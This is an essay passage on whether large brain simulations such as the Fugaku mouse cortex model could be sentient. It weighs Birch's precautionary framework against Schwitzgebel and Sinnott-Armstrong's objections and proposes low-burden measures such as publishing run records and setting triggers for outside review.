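If each rerun counts as a new episode, as functionalists should accept, a hundred runs multiply the result by a hundred. The Fugaku cortex runs too slowly for this to add up quickly, since 14.4 million one-minute runs would take the machine more than 870 years. Reruns of small models can add up faster, because a single graphics card runs the column model faster than real time and anyone can copy the program.

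If the Fugaku cortex feels nothing, a million copies of it feel nothing either. Running a million copies therefore leaves the chance that anything suffers at one in 100,000, but if the model can suffer, there would be a million times as much suffering.

The three approaches differ most when a simulation is run many times. Someone who multiplies chances by harms has to take a million runs much more seriously than one. Someone who ignores any chance below a fixed threshold can ignore the million runs too, which seems reckless if the number keeps growing. On Birch's test, running more copies doesn't make a system a sentience candidate, but if the system became one, precautions would have more harm to prevent.

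### Mistakes in both directions

Birch begins the case for precaution with Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill with brain inflammation and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and explained nothing to her. After she recovered, she reported that having her airway suctioned had been painful and terrifying, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it. Birch thinks treating a sentient being as an object usually does more harm than the opposite mistake.

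Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that caution alone doesn't settle which mistake to avoid. A cautious person who mostly wants to spare fish from pain would restrict fishing, while one who mostly wants to protect the people who live by fishing would wait for better evidence. To know which mistake is usually worse, we would need to know how often each happens and how much harm it does, which depends on the disputed science. They also point out that a free society normally requires good evidence of harm before it restricts what people do.

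Their objection is strong against a ban on present brain simulations. On the illustrative figures, a ban that kept one more mouse in a laboratory for one more day would do more expected harm than millions of one-minute runs. A delay could also hurt patients with epilepsy or Alzheimer's disease, if the models eventually lead to treatments. These benefits are still only hoped for from the Fugaku cortex, and its builders needed data from real mice to make it. But laboratory animals and patients certainly suffer, and there is only a remote chance that the model does.

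Attention is also limited, and a committee might do more good by spending its time on flies than on a simulated cortex. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, but the European animal research laws that cover living mice leave insects out.

Ignoring the question could also cause harm, though later. Birch hopes that emulated brains could replace animal experiments, but warns of an "explosion of suffering" if the emulations are sentient and researchers experiment on them without limit. Habits formed with today's simulations could make that more likely, and so could exaggerated claims that discredit the subject. After the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, many people dismissed the idea of AI sentience as ludicrous. *Dangers on both sides* agrees that Lemoine's evidence was weak but does not consider the subject absurd.

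### What is worth doing now

Much of this conflict disappears if the precautions impose almost no burden. Birch asks whether a precaution is permissible in principle, reduces the risk enough, is no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how we treat similar cases. A ban on running the Fugaku cortex would fail the last two tests. Even a full ethics review for every run would be hard to justify while experiments on living flies need none.

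Keeping a record would pass all four. For each large run, a team could publish the simulated time, the number of repetitions, the inputs, and any disease or injury it simulated. Most of this is already in the team's files, and publishing it would replace one of the guesses in the table with a fact and be useful to other scientists anyway.

A team could also say in advance which changes to its model would lead it to ask for an outside review. Reasonable ones would be:

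- a simulated brainstem that controls arousal and changes how the rest of the network behaves
- a body with needs that the model learns to meet
- avoidance of harmful events that the model learned and nobody programmed
- wiring traced from an individual animal's brain
- runs that last for days of simulated time

Birch recommends that regulation go beyond what current technology requires, because the technology may change faster than the rules. He would also require a licence for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate. A licence seems excessive for a simulated cortex at rest, but a team could work through a list like this in a meeting or two. Unlike Metzinger's moratorium, the list wouldn't reward a team for refusing to investigate, because it depends on what a model contains and does.
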